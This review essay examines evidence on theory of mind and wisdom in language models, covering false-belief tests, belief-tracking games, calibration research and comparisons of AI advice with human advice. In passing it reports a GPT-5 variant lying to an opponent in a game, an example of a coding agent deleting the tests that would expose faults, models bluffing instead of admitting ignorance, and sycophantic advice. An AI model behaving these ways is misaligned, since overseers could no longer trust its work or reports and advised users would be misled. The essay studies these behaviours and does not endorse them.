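"Chocolate" is the right answer only in the original story. GPT-3.5 made the same mistake when the story about the cat was changed. It still predicted that John would look in the old place when both containers were see-through, and when Mark had phoned to tell him about the move. It even gave a 99% probability that Mark, who had moved the cat himself, would think it was still in the basket.

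Ullman argued that a few failures like these should outweigh a high average. If a machine answers a hundred questions such as 5 × 5 correctly and then fails completely on 213 × 261, it probably memorized the easy answers and never learned to multiply.

In a reply that *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* appears to quote, Kosinski pointed out that Ullman had picked two of the forty tasks and written eight true-belief scenarios that an older model failed. This is a fair defence of GPT-4, which had to pass true-belief controls to score its 75%. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, altered the transparent-bag story a little at a time to find out where models went wrong. The models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognize what is in it. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding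 Large Language Models*, report that spelling out such points removed many of the errors, which suggests that the models lacked knowledge about the world rather than the ability to represent beliefs. This helps to diagnose the errors but only partly excuses them, because a person who couldn't work out what other people can see would be bad at predicting those people, whatever the reason.

### Matching answers and acting on them

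In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) think that researchers who disagreed about whether these models have a theory of mind were often asking different questions. Some asked whether a model infers the same mental state as people do when they see someone act, and others asked whether it uses the same computation to get there. They illustrate the difference with the mirror test, in which an animal shows that it recognizes its reflection by touching a red dot on its own forehead. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot, and the robot would pass without recognizing itself. In their view, the favourable studies mostly show that models give the same answers as people, while the unfavourable ones try to show that the computation is different.

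If a capacity is something a system can reliably do, the system doesn't have to compute it the way humans do. Ullman's results still count against GPT-3.5 by this definition, because the model didn't answer as a person would, that Sam can see the popcorn through the plastic. Hu and colleagues also warn that developers of commercial models may keep training them on published test items. A model that answers the popcorn question correctly today may have learned that specific item.

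In 2025, Matthew Riemer and colleagues also criticized most benchmarks for testing only literal theory of mind, which is tracking or predicting what others think and do. They distinguish this from functional theory of mind, which is acting sensibly on those predictions. A player who keeps choosing scissors after noticing that the opponent always plays rock has only the literal kind. The team found that models did much worse when they had to use their predictions in a repeated game.

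*Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (Pang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) recommends building a case from many experiments, each ruling out another simple explanation, as researchers do with animals and infants. Several experiments published in 2026 do this by making models act in unfamiliar situations.

### Ask, tell or pass

The most informative of them is a game described in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, March 2026). The model is player A and has a teammate, B, and two opponents, C and D. Objects go in and out of a bag, a box and a basket. Players can't see inside the containers, but anyone in the room knows what happens there. Anyone outside learns only who enters and leaves.

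At the end of a scenario, the model is told which player will have to name the contents of one container. A correct answer earns that player's team one point. Before the player answers, the model can ask another player what is in a container, tell another player what is in one, or pass. Asking or telling loses half a point, while passing carries no penalty.

Suppose B puts an apple in the bag and leaves the room. D then moves the apple to the box and puts a ball in the bag. B will have to say what is in the bag. The model should tell B about the ball, because B will otherwise answer "an apple", and telling B loses half a point but a correct answer gains a full one. If B had stayed in the room, the model should pass. If C, an opponent with the same outdated belief, had to answer instead, the model should also pass and let C answer wrongly.

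Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024. Each model played each of the 26 scenarios ten times, with different objects and containers. Ten people played each scenario once. In each task, a player who always chose the same one of the two plausible actions would be right half the time. To check that the game was unfamiliar, Ackerman searched about 4.6 trillion tokens of public training text for twelve distinctive phrases from the game and found them rare or absent. Developers' private training data could still contain something similar.

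Many of the models had to answer immediately, without a reasoning trace. Ackerman reports that when they answered this way, models from before mid-2025 did no better than chance on any task, while the most recent ones matched people at modelling others. But GPT-4o, released by OpenAI in May 2024, acted correctly 90% of the time when it had to notice that its teammate's information was out of date. When Ackerman ran further checks on seven of the more successful models, only GPT-5.2 was far above chance at distinguishing a teammate's false belief from a true one. It scored 98%, and the other six scored between 53% and 63%.

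One of these checks replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed. The table gives the average scores of the seven models, all without reasoning.

| What the model had to work out | From the story | From the list |
|---|---|---|
| Whether its own information might be out of date | 53% | 92% |
| Whether its teammate's information was out of date | 89% | 98% |
| Whether its teammate's belief was true or false | 64% | 97% |
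| Whether the player who needed information was a teammate or an opponent | 61% | 77% |

The models could mostly choose the right action once they had the list, so they understood the rules, but they had trouble turning the story into a usable record of who knew what. Weaker models mostly gained nothing from the list.

When Ackerman asked six of these models in words what B believed was in the container, they answered 99.7% of the false-belief questions correctly. Yet most did poorly when they had to act on whether B's belief was true. Without reasoning, they tended to tell B what was in the container even when B's belief was already correct. This is close to Riemer's distinction, since the models could report B's belief but often didn't use it to decide when to keep quiet.

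When they wrote out their reasoning, the best models were nearly perfect on every task. Some also lied effectively. In one scenario, C correctly believed that the bag held an apple, and a version of GPT-5 that wrote out its reasoning told C that it held a brick. The lie carried a half-point penalty but could stop the other team from scoring. The newest models lied less than their predecessors, possibly because developers had trained their character differently. Whether a lie is useful depends on what the opponent already believes, so these lies are evidence of social cognition. However, Ackerman can't rule out that the models were following patterns from stories about deception.

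The human comparison is rough, because "human-level" here means about as good as ten people recruited through online groups interested in AI alignment. Ackerman, who recruited them, suspects that they were brighter and more attentive than average. Their scores show that the game makes sense and that people can play it.

### Not knowing that one doesn't know

Without a reasoning trace, no model in Ackerman's tests did notably better than chance at recognizing its own ignorance. In a typical scenario, C puts an apple in a box, then the model leaves the room while the others, including B, stay behind. The model will later have to say what is in the box. Ackerman counts asking B as correct, because someone may have moved the apple while the model was away.

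Passing isn't obviously a mistake, though. A player who asks B and gets a true answer gains one point but loses half a point for asking. A player who passes gains a full point if the apple is still there. Asking is therefore better only if the apple is more likely gone than not, and the story contains no mention of anyone touching it.

But two of Ackerman's checks suggest that the models really have a blind spot. When asked directly, with no points at stake, whether they knew for certain what was in the container, six models were right only 61.5% of the time on average, compared with 95% for whether B knew. And when the list stated what had been in the container when the model left, and added that things can happen while it is out of the room, six of the seven models acted correctly every time. Once reminded that they might not know the contents, they treated asking as the right response.

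Reasoning often supplied that reminder. GPT-5 passed when it had to answer at once, but when it could reason first, it wrote that the others had stayed in the room and could have moved things, and it asked B. Models did better when their reasoning traces referred to the player as "I" instead of "you", but models that used "I" a great many times often kept insisting that they knew the answer. Children also seem to find this hard, and to recognize this kind of ignorance in themselves only after the age of five.

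### Counting changes of belief

Ackerman also tested whether models that did well at modelling others were tracking beliefs or reacting to surface features of the story. Some scenarios contained extra events that changed nobody's knowledge. Others had the same number of events as a comparison set but more changes in what someone knew or believed. For example, B sees an apple put into a bag, then leaves. Someone swaps the apple for a ball, making B's belief about the contents false, and later puts the apple back, making it true again.

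Extra events made little consistent difference to models that answered without reasoning, but extra changes of belief lowered their scores. A system that keeps a record of what B believes has to update it at every change, and each update can go wrong. Extra events should affect a system that responds to the general look of a story at least as much as extra changes of belief do. The pattern therefore suggests that these models were tracking beliefs to some extent.

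If a model makes more mistakes as changes of belief accumulate, that doesn't prove it is tracking beliefs. It might use a shortcut such as "tell B if anything moved while B was out", which works in simple stories but fails when an apple is taken out of a bag and put back. The shortcut would therefore produce the same pattern of mistakes. Ackerman calls the evidence suggestive, which seems right. Looking at which mistakes the models made could help, because a model using this shortcut would tell B things B already knows rather than make random errors.

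### Fruit and films

In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model applies the same understanding of people in different situations. They invented two small worlds with the same structure.

In one world, Jason stands next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about fifty steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside, but he has a belief about what each container holds, and he likes apples, oranges or both. In the other world, a visitor to a foreign film festival can see a film that starts in 5 minutes or one that starts in 90. Each is an action film, a romance or a mixture. The early film corresponds to the box, the late film to the basket, and the genres to the fruits. In both worlds, a sensible person takes the nearer or earlier option unless they expect to dislike it and think the other is better.

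In November 2024, Muchovej's team gave GPT-4o every combination and recorded the probability it gave each answer. In both worlds, its predictions about what people would do were closer to a rule that included beliefs, desires and costs than to rules that left some of these out. The agreement was weaker for films. The researchers then measured how well its answers in one world predicted its answers in the other, using a correlation where 1 means perfectly and 0 means not at all.

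| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two worlds |
|---|---|
| What the person would do | 0.48 |
| What the person believed | 0.78 |
| What the person liked | 0.18 |
| Both beliefs and likes together | 0.39 |

They also checked GPT-4o's answers against each other within each world. If the model explains Jason's walk to the basket by inferring that he dislikes oranges, it should also predict the walk when told that he dislikes oranges and has the same beliefs. It didn't do this reliably in either world.

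Muchovej and colleagues deny that GPT-4o has a theory of mind. They hold that a theory of mind must be an actual theory, meaning a single account of how beliefs and desires cause actions, used both to predict and to explain them, whether the subject is fruit or films. The account could differ from ours and even be mistaken. GPT-4o's individual answers were often sensible, but they didn't seem to come from any such account.

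The evidence is strongest for desires, where the correlation of 0.18 is very low. The 0.48 for actions is harder to interpret. Waiting another 85 minutes for a film is a bigger sacrifice than walking fifty steps, so a sensible person might not treat the two alike. Also, 85% of the predictions under the human-like rule are "the nearer one", which leaves little variation to correlate. The study gives no correlations for people, so it is unknown how close to 1 theirs would be.

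The 2024 study also tested only one model. The researchers expect other models to perform similarly but leave the question open. In Ackerman's game, without reasoning, GPT-4o correctly judged whether a teammate's belief was true or false 63% of the time, and GPT-5.2 did so 98% of the time. The 2024 result shows that a model can give socially sensible answers without a unified theory behind them, but it can't show that current models lack one. Testing that would require repeating the experiment on current models, with and without reasoning traces.

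### Shared machinery inside the networks

If a model has a general way of representing what people think, it should use that ability for more than stories about hidden objects. Pragmatics, or working out what someone means beyond their literal words, is a natural place to test this. For example, a guest who says the room is chilly may want the host to close the window.

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, tested 48 open models on 22 sets of theory-of-mind questions and 16 sets of pragmatics questions. Models that were better at one were usually better at the other, with a correlation of 0.68. Scores on theory of mind predicted scores on pragmatics better than general language ability did. This fits the idea that models use some of the same mechanisms for both, and suggests that the correlation isn't only due to some models being better at everything.

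Tsvilodub's team then looked inside the networks with a method from neuroscience. Neuroscientists find the brain regions involved in thinking about minds by comparing activity while people read stories about false beliefs with activity while they read control stories, such as ones about misleading pictures. The team similarly looked for units that respond differently to stories about mental states and to control stories. Experiments on these units gave what the team calls suggestive evidence of shared machinery. Such evidence would distinguish a general method from a collection of tricks. However, the largest model tested had 72 billion weights, and the finding may not carry over to the leading commercial models.

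### Choosing the same word

Lawrence proposes that people learned to understand one another because they can say so little, which makes coordination without any communication a natural test. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model play a tailor and a surgeon. Each chose one of four words ("bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" or "stitches"), and they won only if they chose the same one.

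If each player knows who the other is, "stitches" is the obvious choice for both. If the tailor knows about the surgeon but the surgeon knows nothing about the tailor, the tailor should give up "fabric" and choose "scalpel". The surgeon, who knows that the other player knows about the surgeon, should choose it too. If neither knows who the other is, the researchers expected both to choose "bicycle", which has nothing to do with either job.

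Gemini 3.1 Pro, a leading Google model at the time, chose the expected words almost every time in the first two situations. It struggled in the third unless the prompt told it to think about what the other player knew. Most of the other 13 models chose the expected word only 20% to 30% of the time when one player lacked information, and even less often when both players did. These models often acted as if their partner knew what they knew, and they did only slightly better than two players choosing at random, who would both choose the expected word one time in sixteen.

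The results are weak evidence about leading models in general, because Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only one tested and most of the others were small. Gemini also wrote the scenarios and judged the models' reasoning, which may have favoured it. No people played the game, so it isn't clear that two strangers would settle on "bicycle" either.

### Changing what someone believes

In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) gave models tasks in which they had to influence what characters believed by arranging what those characters saw. A model might have to make Olivia believe that a clock is in the cupboard when it isn't. It could move objects and send characters in and out of rooms, but it couldn't persuade them by talking. One solution is to put the clock in the cupboard while Olivia watches, send her out of the room, and then remove the clock.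 Harder tasks combined several goals, or required the model to give one character a belief about what another believed.

The researchers also turned each task into questions about a finished story to compare answering with acting. The figures below are for the 440 tasks that involved false beliefs.

| Model | Answered every question correctly | Brought about the beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
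| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

Three of these models show the gap Riemer described, but GPT-5 doesn't. It was also the only model to outperform the human participants. The difference between it and the others isn't well explained, and GPT-5 sometimes succeeded at a task after failing the corresponding questions.

The forty human participants came from Prolific, an online recruitment service, and had first passed two simple versions of the task. Unlike the models, they could drag things around on a screen. Their results were steadier, however. When the same tasks moved between a hospital, a hotel, a wedding and two other settings, the participants' success rate typically varied by about one percentage point and GPT-5's by nearly five. The setting shouldn't affect the answer to a question such as where Olivia thinks the clock is. Slater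 and colleagues suggest that the models may rely more on associations between words.

### How much of social cognition the tests cover

Someone who wants to credit these systems with social cognition can now point to much more than passes on the Sally-Anne test. Recent models have tracked beliefs in unfamiliar games, acted on them, deceived opponents when it paid, and arranged events so that a character would form a particular belief. Recall of famous test questions can't explain this. Many researchers credit apes with a basic theory of mind on the strength of a few ingenious experiments. (Apes, of course, haven't read about Sally and Anne.)

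A sceptic can reply that the results are too uneven to reflect a single capacity. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 46 kinds of task, having them answer directly, without reasoning first. GPT-5.1 scored 96% on hidden emotions but only 62% on a task about how seeing leads to knowing, which young children master before the hidden-emotion task. On questions about what another person perceives, the typical score was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so something was misleading the models. The people who labelled these questions agreed on every answer.

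Uneven performance counts against a broad claim, but not against a narrower one. A colour-blind person may misjudge what others see in a painting and still understand them well. Models often need a reasoning trace, but this matters little if they have one in normal use, because the whole system is being judged, just as we don't test accountants without paper. With a trace, the best recent models reason about what others know and believe well enough that it would be odd to keep saying that evidence of this ability is missing. This is harder to say of social cognition as a whole, which also includes responding to people.

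In Tong and colleagues' tests, models scored near the top of the scale at identifying feelings in short written scenes with four possible answers. In everyday life, someone whose friend says "I'm fine" when he isn't has to recognize this without a list of options, and then work out how to respond. Ackerman's game and Slater's tasks were about knowledge and belief, and both papers leave open whether their findings extend to desires, intentions and feelings.

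In live interaction, people may behave unexpectedly. Slater's characters went wherever the model sent them, and Tong's scenes ended before the questions began. *Understanding Mental States to Guide Social Influence in Multi-Person Group Dialogue* (Liang and Nakamura, 2026) came somewhat closer to live interaction, using conversations among four characters over five connected scenes. GPT-4o chose a suitable supportive remark 62% to 77% of the time, depending on the kind of mental state involved, and in some cases was not far behind people. When it had to predict or explain how the remark would change the group, or plan several steps ahead, it was right only 33% to 41% of the time, compared with 75% to 79% for people. But the characters followed a script, the answers were multiple-choice, and all the models tested date from 2023 and 2024.

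Lasting relationships are even harder to test. A colleague of ten years remembers who took the credit for a project and which jokes stopped being funny after a divorce. None of these experiments gave a model that kind of history with anyone. Researchers could give a model several months of messages between two consenting people, have it predict how each will react to the next awkward request, and compare its predictions with those of a mutual friend. To test how the model itself responds, they would have to let it send some of the messages.

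## General wisdom in artificial systems

General wisdom includes judgements such as whether to make an awkward request of a friend. A model that could predict the friend's reaction would still have to make that judgement. Psychologists have found ways to score wisdom in people, and researchers have started to try similar methods on language models.

### How psychologists score wisdom

In Berlin in the 1980s and 1990s, Paul Baltes, Ursula Staudinger and their colleagues treated wisdom as expertise in the important and difficult matters of life. They gave people a short dilemma, such as that of a 15-year-old girl who wants to marry right away, and asked them to think aloud about what she should consider and do. Trained raters then marked each transcript from 1 to 7 on five criteria:

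- factual knowledge about human nature and the course of life
- procedural knowledge, meaning ways of handling life's problems
- contextualism, or attention to people's circumstances
- value relativism, or allowing for the different things people reasonably care about
- recognizing and managing uncertainty

A respondent who simply forbids the marriage gets low marks. A better respondent might call it a bad idea in most cases but ask whether the girl is seriously ill, has just lost her parents or lives where people marry young.

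Igor Grossmann, who ran the experiments on infidelity with Ethan Kross, puts more weight on how people reason than on what they know. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024), which Grossmann co-wrote, lists the elements of his model as intellectual humility, seeking out other people's viewpoints, integrating those viewpoints, and flexibility when circumstances change. *Dear AI*, a 2024 BBC article by the science writer David Robson, describes how Grossmann's team measured such reasoning. Participants discussed letters to an advice column and newspaper reports of international conflicts, and raters scored their responses for these qualities and for seeking a compromise.

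People who score higher report happier relationships, less brooding and more satisfaction with life, and Robson writes that the scores predict wellbeing better than IQ alone does. But these are mostly reports of how people feel, and there is less evidence about what they do. In a 2017 study of economic games, Grossmann's team found that the link between deliberation and cooperation depended on how wisely people deliberated. A single score also can't describe someone in every situation, since people reason more wisely about a friend's troubles than about their own, as they did in the infidelity experiments.

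Asking people to rate their own humility is a poor way to measure it. In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (2026), experts and language models completed a humility questionnaire and assessed cases. The models rated themselves much humbler, averaging 41 points to the experts' 29. In both groups, respondents with higher scores were no better at making decisions that fitted their own assessments of the cases.

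### A father who won't have a carer

Suppose a friend writes that her father is 84, lives alone and has fallen twice since Christmas, but refuses to have a carer. She asks how to make him accept one. A poor answer tells her that safety comes first and that she should book the carer. A better answer might earn marks on the Berlin criteria like this:

| Criterion | What the answer might include |
|---|---|
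| Factual knowledge | Someone who has fallen is likelier to fall again, and a refusal can come from fear of losing one's home or from early dementia |
| Procedural knowledge | Ask him what he dreads about a carer, and begin with something smaller, such as a handrail |
| Contextualism | He nursed his wife through her last illness, so carers may remind him of her death |
| Value relativism | He may reasonably prefer a risky life at home to a safe one that he hates, if he understands the risk |
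| Uncertainty | Nobody knows whether he will fall again, so try an arrangement for a month and agree on what would change it |

Grossmann's raters would also look for an admission that the adviser has heard only the daughter's side, and for a compromise, such as a weekly cleaner who would notice if something was wrong.

A wise adviser might also question what she is asking for. She wants to make her father accept a carer, but presumably what she cares about is that he is safe and that they are still speaking. Chang (2026), in *Architectural Wisdom*, treats this as the essential difference between wisdom and intelligence, since intelligence is used to pursue a goal and wisdom to judge whether anyone should pursue it. In one of Chang's examples, a programming agent told to clean up a repository deletes the tests that would have revealed faults in the code. The agent may only have misunderstood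 its instructions, and a more intelligent one might not have. Chang also argues that a very intelligent system could have terrible goals. That is a better reason to separate intelligence from wisdom, though it mainly shows that intelligence doesn't guarantee concern for others.

A written answer leaves much of wisdom untested. The raters can't tell whether the adviser would have noticed that the daughter was exhausted, waited a day before mentioning dementia, or rung back a month later. In conversation, a good adviser would probably ask several questions before recommending anything. If the daughter then replied that she was sick of hearing about her father's feelings, a wise friend may stand by the advice, while a flatterer would give in. A fluent writer can also gain marks with unhelpful remarks that fit any dilemma, such as "every family is different".

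### Metacognition as the missing part

Johnson and colleagues think the main thing machines lack is metacognition, the monitoring and regulating of one's own thinking. They start from problems that nobody can solve by calculation. In the father's case, for example, freedom and safety have no common scale, nobody can list everything that might happen to him, and living with a carer might change what he wants.

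People handle such problems with rules of thumb, or by imagining how events might unfold. But the rules conflict, since the daughter would overrule her father if she followed "safety first" and wouldn't if she followed "respect his wishes." Johnson and colleagues say metacognition helps here by finding missing information, choosing between conflicting strategies, and checking that the result makes sense. The daughter's friend might ask what the doctor said, then decide that the daughter should respect her father's wishes as long as he understands the risk. But the friend should abandon that conclusion on learning that the father has twice left the gas on.

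In the version of the paper published in 2026, Johnson and colleagues narrow the claim. They distinguish ordinary checking, such as going back over a sum, from perspectival metacognition, their term for weighing and coordinating different people's points of view. They consider the second "the current weak link for wise AI". The paper is an opinion article without a new experiment. Its evidence is that models invent answers instead of admitting ignorance, and misjudge their own abilities and the strength of their evidence. These failures concern facts, so they don't show that models are especially bad at weighing different people's interests, such as a daughter's and her father's.

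The paper offers two explanations for the weakness. One is that training usually rewards a model's output and not its reasoning, so a model may learn to imitate a wise person's decisions without learning how to reach them. Developers could respond by rewarding a model only when it both picks a suitable strategy and gives a suitable answer. The other is that the network's design makes it incapable of wise reasoning, however much it is trained. While a language model computes a token, its later layers send nothing back to its earlier ones. This explanation is weaker for models that write out a reasoning trace, because they can read what they have written and correct it.

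None of this requires the machine to be conscious. *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance* (Ji, Grossmann and Karimi, 2026) defines metacognition functionally, as a system's use of information about its own states and outputs to manage what it does next. Monitoring that changes nothing doesn't count. By this standard, a model that notes it has heard only one side is using metacognition if it then asks about the other, but not if it goes on to condemn the father.

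Johnson and colleagues accept that wisdom involves more than metacognition, since most psychological models also include concern for other people. A successful swindler needs to see things from the victim's point of view and to know what he can't get away with. Better metacognition alone might therefore make a machine shrewder without making it wiser.

### Knowing when one doesn't know

Recognizing one's own ignorance is the easiest part of wisdom to measure, because researchers can compare a model's confidence with whether its answers are correct. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. But a model that gives every answer with 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong. Researchers therefore also measure metacognitive sensitivity,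 which is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

Sensitivity is easier to achieve for someone who is good at the task, so psychologists correct for this with a ratio:

M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

d′ measures how well someone tells the alternatives apart, and meta-d′ measures, on the same scale, how well their confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. A ratio of meta-d′ to d′ of 1 means the confidence reflects all the information behind the answers. With a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1.4, the ratio is 0.7, so the confidence reflects only some of that information.

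*Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research and reports that language models generally have weak to moderate metacognitive sensitivity, with mixed results on calibration. The models were largely overconfident. In one set of experiments, people adjusted their confidence after seeing how they had done, but models had trouble doing so. Models did better than people on a few tasks, such as judging which of their predictions about American football games were reliable, but these experiments often had fewer than fifty examples.

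Better reasoning doesn't automatically bring better self-assessment. In a study of digit puzzles, long reasoning traces improved the models' answers but made it harder for them to judge whether those answers were right. Other abilities have improved quickly. GPT-5 was about as good as people at reporting how much weight it had given to different factors in a decision, while the older GPT-4o was not.

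Some of the models' apparent weakness in judging their own reliability comes from how researchers ask them to rate their confidence. When models used a scale from 0 to 100, over 75% of their ratings fell on just three values. A scale from 0 to 20 consistently improved their M-ratios. A model may therefore have better information about its own reliability than its percentage ratings show.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often AI models guess. Its test, AA-Omniscience, consists of factual questions that a model can decline to answer. Among the questions a model failed to answer correctly, the firm calculates how often the model guessed instead of declining. The rates vary widely, even among leading models.

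Models vary in how often they guess when they don't know the answer, which suggests that guessing depends on what developers reward rather than on an inability of machines to hold back. Suppose a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. Guessing then never lowers the score, so training on that scheme encourages it. If a wrong answer loses k points, a guess is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above k/(1 + k), which is 50% when a mistake loses one point and 75% when it loses three. OpenAI researchers argued in 2025 that most benchmarks use the scheme without a penalty and that models therefore learn to bluff. Liu and colleagues also describe experiments in which developers rewarded models for judging their own accuracy, and the models then expressed their uncertainty more faithfully.

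The firm's figures can't prove that training incentives are the cause, because the models also differ in size, data and design. Models that fail to admit ignorance are also not always bluffing. In Ackerman's game, models that had to answer without reasoning often failed to recognize what they didn't know, even when no points were at stake.

A model can also get a low guessing rate by declining to answer, and one that declined every question would score 0%. A model that answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 15 of the other 30 has a rate of 50%, while one that answers 40 correctly and guesses wrongly on 3 of the other 60 has a rate of 5%. The second model is the better one to ask about drug doses, but most people would prefer the first for a quiz.

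Even a perfectly calibrated model could be a poor adviser. It might correctly put the father's chance of another fall this year at 40%, and the daughter would still not know whether to overrule him. No fact settles how much his independence is worth, so calibration doesn't apply to that question. Johnson and colleagues similarly point out that existing tests of metacognition use well-defined tasks with clear answers and leave out the messy problems that call for wisdom.

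### Chatbots against columnists and pilots

Few experiments have scored models and people on the same dilemmas, and most used models from 2023 or 2024. The experiment closest to the psychologists' own method was an informal one for Robson's article. Grossmann turned letters to the advice column Dear Abby into prompts for GPT-4 and Claude Opus, and three research assistants scored the replies.

In one letter, a newly married woman complained that her husband insisted that they go to bed at the same time. GPT-4 suggested an honest talk, a compromise and perhaps counselling. It got two points out of three for recognizing that things could change, for seeking a compromise and for considering how the conflict might be resolved. It got none for intellectual humility or for considering other perspectives, because it called the husband's behaviour controlling after hearing only from the wife. Both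 models showed much the same pattern on the other letters. Grossmann thought the models seemed better than people in several respects but not in humility, and called the exercise "quick and dirty". No human group answered the same prompts.

Situational judgement tests are more controlled but narrower. PsyPost's *AI chatbots outperform humans in evaluating social situations, study finds* describes a test that gave five chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, twelve scenarios with four possible actions each. The chatbots had to pick the actions that 109 experts had judged best and worst. Each took the test ten times, and the best of them outscored a comparison group of 276 applicants for pilot training. This shows that the chatbots could recognize what experts recommend when it was among the listed options, but the daughter has no such list to choose from.

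Knowledge at Wharton reports a 2023 experiment that compared ChatGPT's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah on twenty dilemmas from The Ethicist, his column in *The New York Times*. Readers who didn't know which adviser was which preferred ChatGPT's advice 59.6% of the time. Ethics professors and clergy found neither adviser clearly more useful.

The Decoder's *ChatGPT gives better advice* describes a larger comparison, which used GPT-4 and fifty questions from ten advice columns. The 404 participants found the chatbot's replies more balanced, thorough, empathetic and helpful than the columnists'. GPT-4's replies were often longer, but they were again rated higher when the researchers limited them to about the columnists' length, according to the researchers' Freethink article *Move over, agony aunt*. Most participants still said they would rather take their own problems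 to a human.

Columnists are an odd standard because they write to entertain thousands of readers as well as to help one. A columnist quoted in the Freethink article told a woman to pull herself together and try a long-distance relationship, and cited dolphins in support. It isn't hard to write a more balanced and empathetic reply. Scientific American's *Please Don't Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* adds that models may give contradictory moral advice when a question is reworded. A wise adviser's view of the father shouldn't depend on whether his daughter writes "refuses" or "would rather not".

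Readers may also prefer advice because it is agreeable. *Tailored to you* (2026) summarizes research by Myra Cheng and colleagues that compared advice from several models with advice from ordinary people. The models were more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell people what they want to hear. Sycophancy would raise a model's ratings while making it a worse adviser. Single-reply tests can easily miss this because the daughter has no chance to object.

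Newer tests score the reasoning itself rather than readers' preferences. *MoReBench* (2025) gives judges a list of points that good reasoning about each dilemma should include or avoid. To check that the lists didn't favour one conclusion, it had experts write high-quality arguments for both possible choices in thirty cases. The two sets scored almost the same, 0.53 and 0.55. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) had 13 models write such lists for 500 dilemmas, with weights from +3 for something critically important to −3 for something critically harmful. The negative weights allow a smooth answer to lose marks for a serious mistake. But a model that can write or satisfy a good list has shown only that it knows what wise written reasoning looks like.

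### Whether wisdom takes a lived life

Some psychologists would say that a written answer can show only knowledge about life, not wisdom. Monika Ardelt has criticized the Berlin researchers for measuring such knowledge and calling it wisdom. Ardelt defines wisdom as a set of personal qualities, including compassion and a habit of questioning one's own beliefs, that people develop by reflecting on their experiences. Judith Glück and Susan Bluck also trace wisdom to reflection on experience. On either account, an AI model with no life experience could repeat wise advice but could not be wise.

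The computer scientist Thilo Hagendorff takes almost the opposite view. He told Scientific American that one person can learn from only so many books and social experiences, while a language model "basically knows the Internet". A model can learn from thousands of accounts of grief and of ageing parents, including some written by the parents.

Studies of people give this reply some support. Robson reports that wise reasoning tends to improve with age but that in Japan younger adults score about as highly as older ones, perhaps because of their schooling. Decades of experience are apparently not the only route to a high score. Baltes and Staudinger's group found that clinical psychologists scored higher than people in other professions, and much of what psychologists learn at work comes from other people's lives. (Psychologists also designed the test, and people who are already thoughtful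 may be drawn to the job.)

A clinical psychologist who gives bad advice may see the client again two weeks later and learn how it turned out. Written accounts rarely record what an adviser said, whether anyone followed the advice, and how things stood two years later. People also write more about dramatic quarrels than about the ones they avoided. A model may therefore lack a record of how advice turned out more than it lacks a life of its own, and researchers could collect such a record.

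Ardelt could reply that someone with good judgement but no compassion may be a good source of advice but isn't wise. But this reply makes wisdom partly a matter of character, which an experiment on advice can't measure.

### Advice that people follow

Many people already act on what chatbots tell them. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 2,302 people chosen to represent the British population. Of those who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for twenty minutes, 75% later said they had followed its advice, but the advice did not improve their wellbeing.

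Persuasive advice is not necessarily wise. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett found that people rated human advisers as more trustworthy than language models but were equally persuaded by both in everyday moral dilemmas. *Tailored to you* notes that few people adopted moral advice when the model justified it badly, so people do pay some attention to the reasons, but good-sounding reasons can still support bad advice.

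The trial by Luettgau and colleagues is weaker evidence that the advice was unwise. Twenty minutes of advice may not change how happy someone is, even if the advice is excellent, and some good decisions are painful at first. The trial also used GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

A more informative trial would recruit people who face a real decision and randomly assign them to a current model, an experienced human adviser or no adviser. A year or two later, researchers would ask participants whether they regretted what they did and how their relationships had fared. The researchers would have to compare everyone assigned to each group, not just those who took the advice, because people who follow advice may differ from those who ignore it. The groups would also need to be large because good advice can turn out badly, as when an elderly father accepts a carer and falls anyway. If 55% of people without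 an adviser were content with their decision, researchers would need about 1,500 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60%.

Such a trial could show whether answers that score well on the psychologists' criteria lead to better decisions, which nobody has established for machines. Developers could also train models on the results, but a model trained to maximize the daughter's satisfaction might learn to agree with her, so the researchers should ask her father as well.
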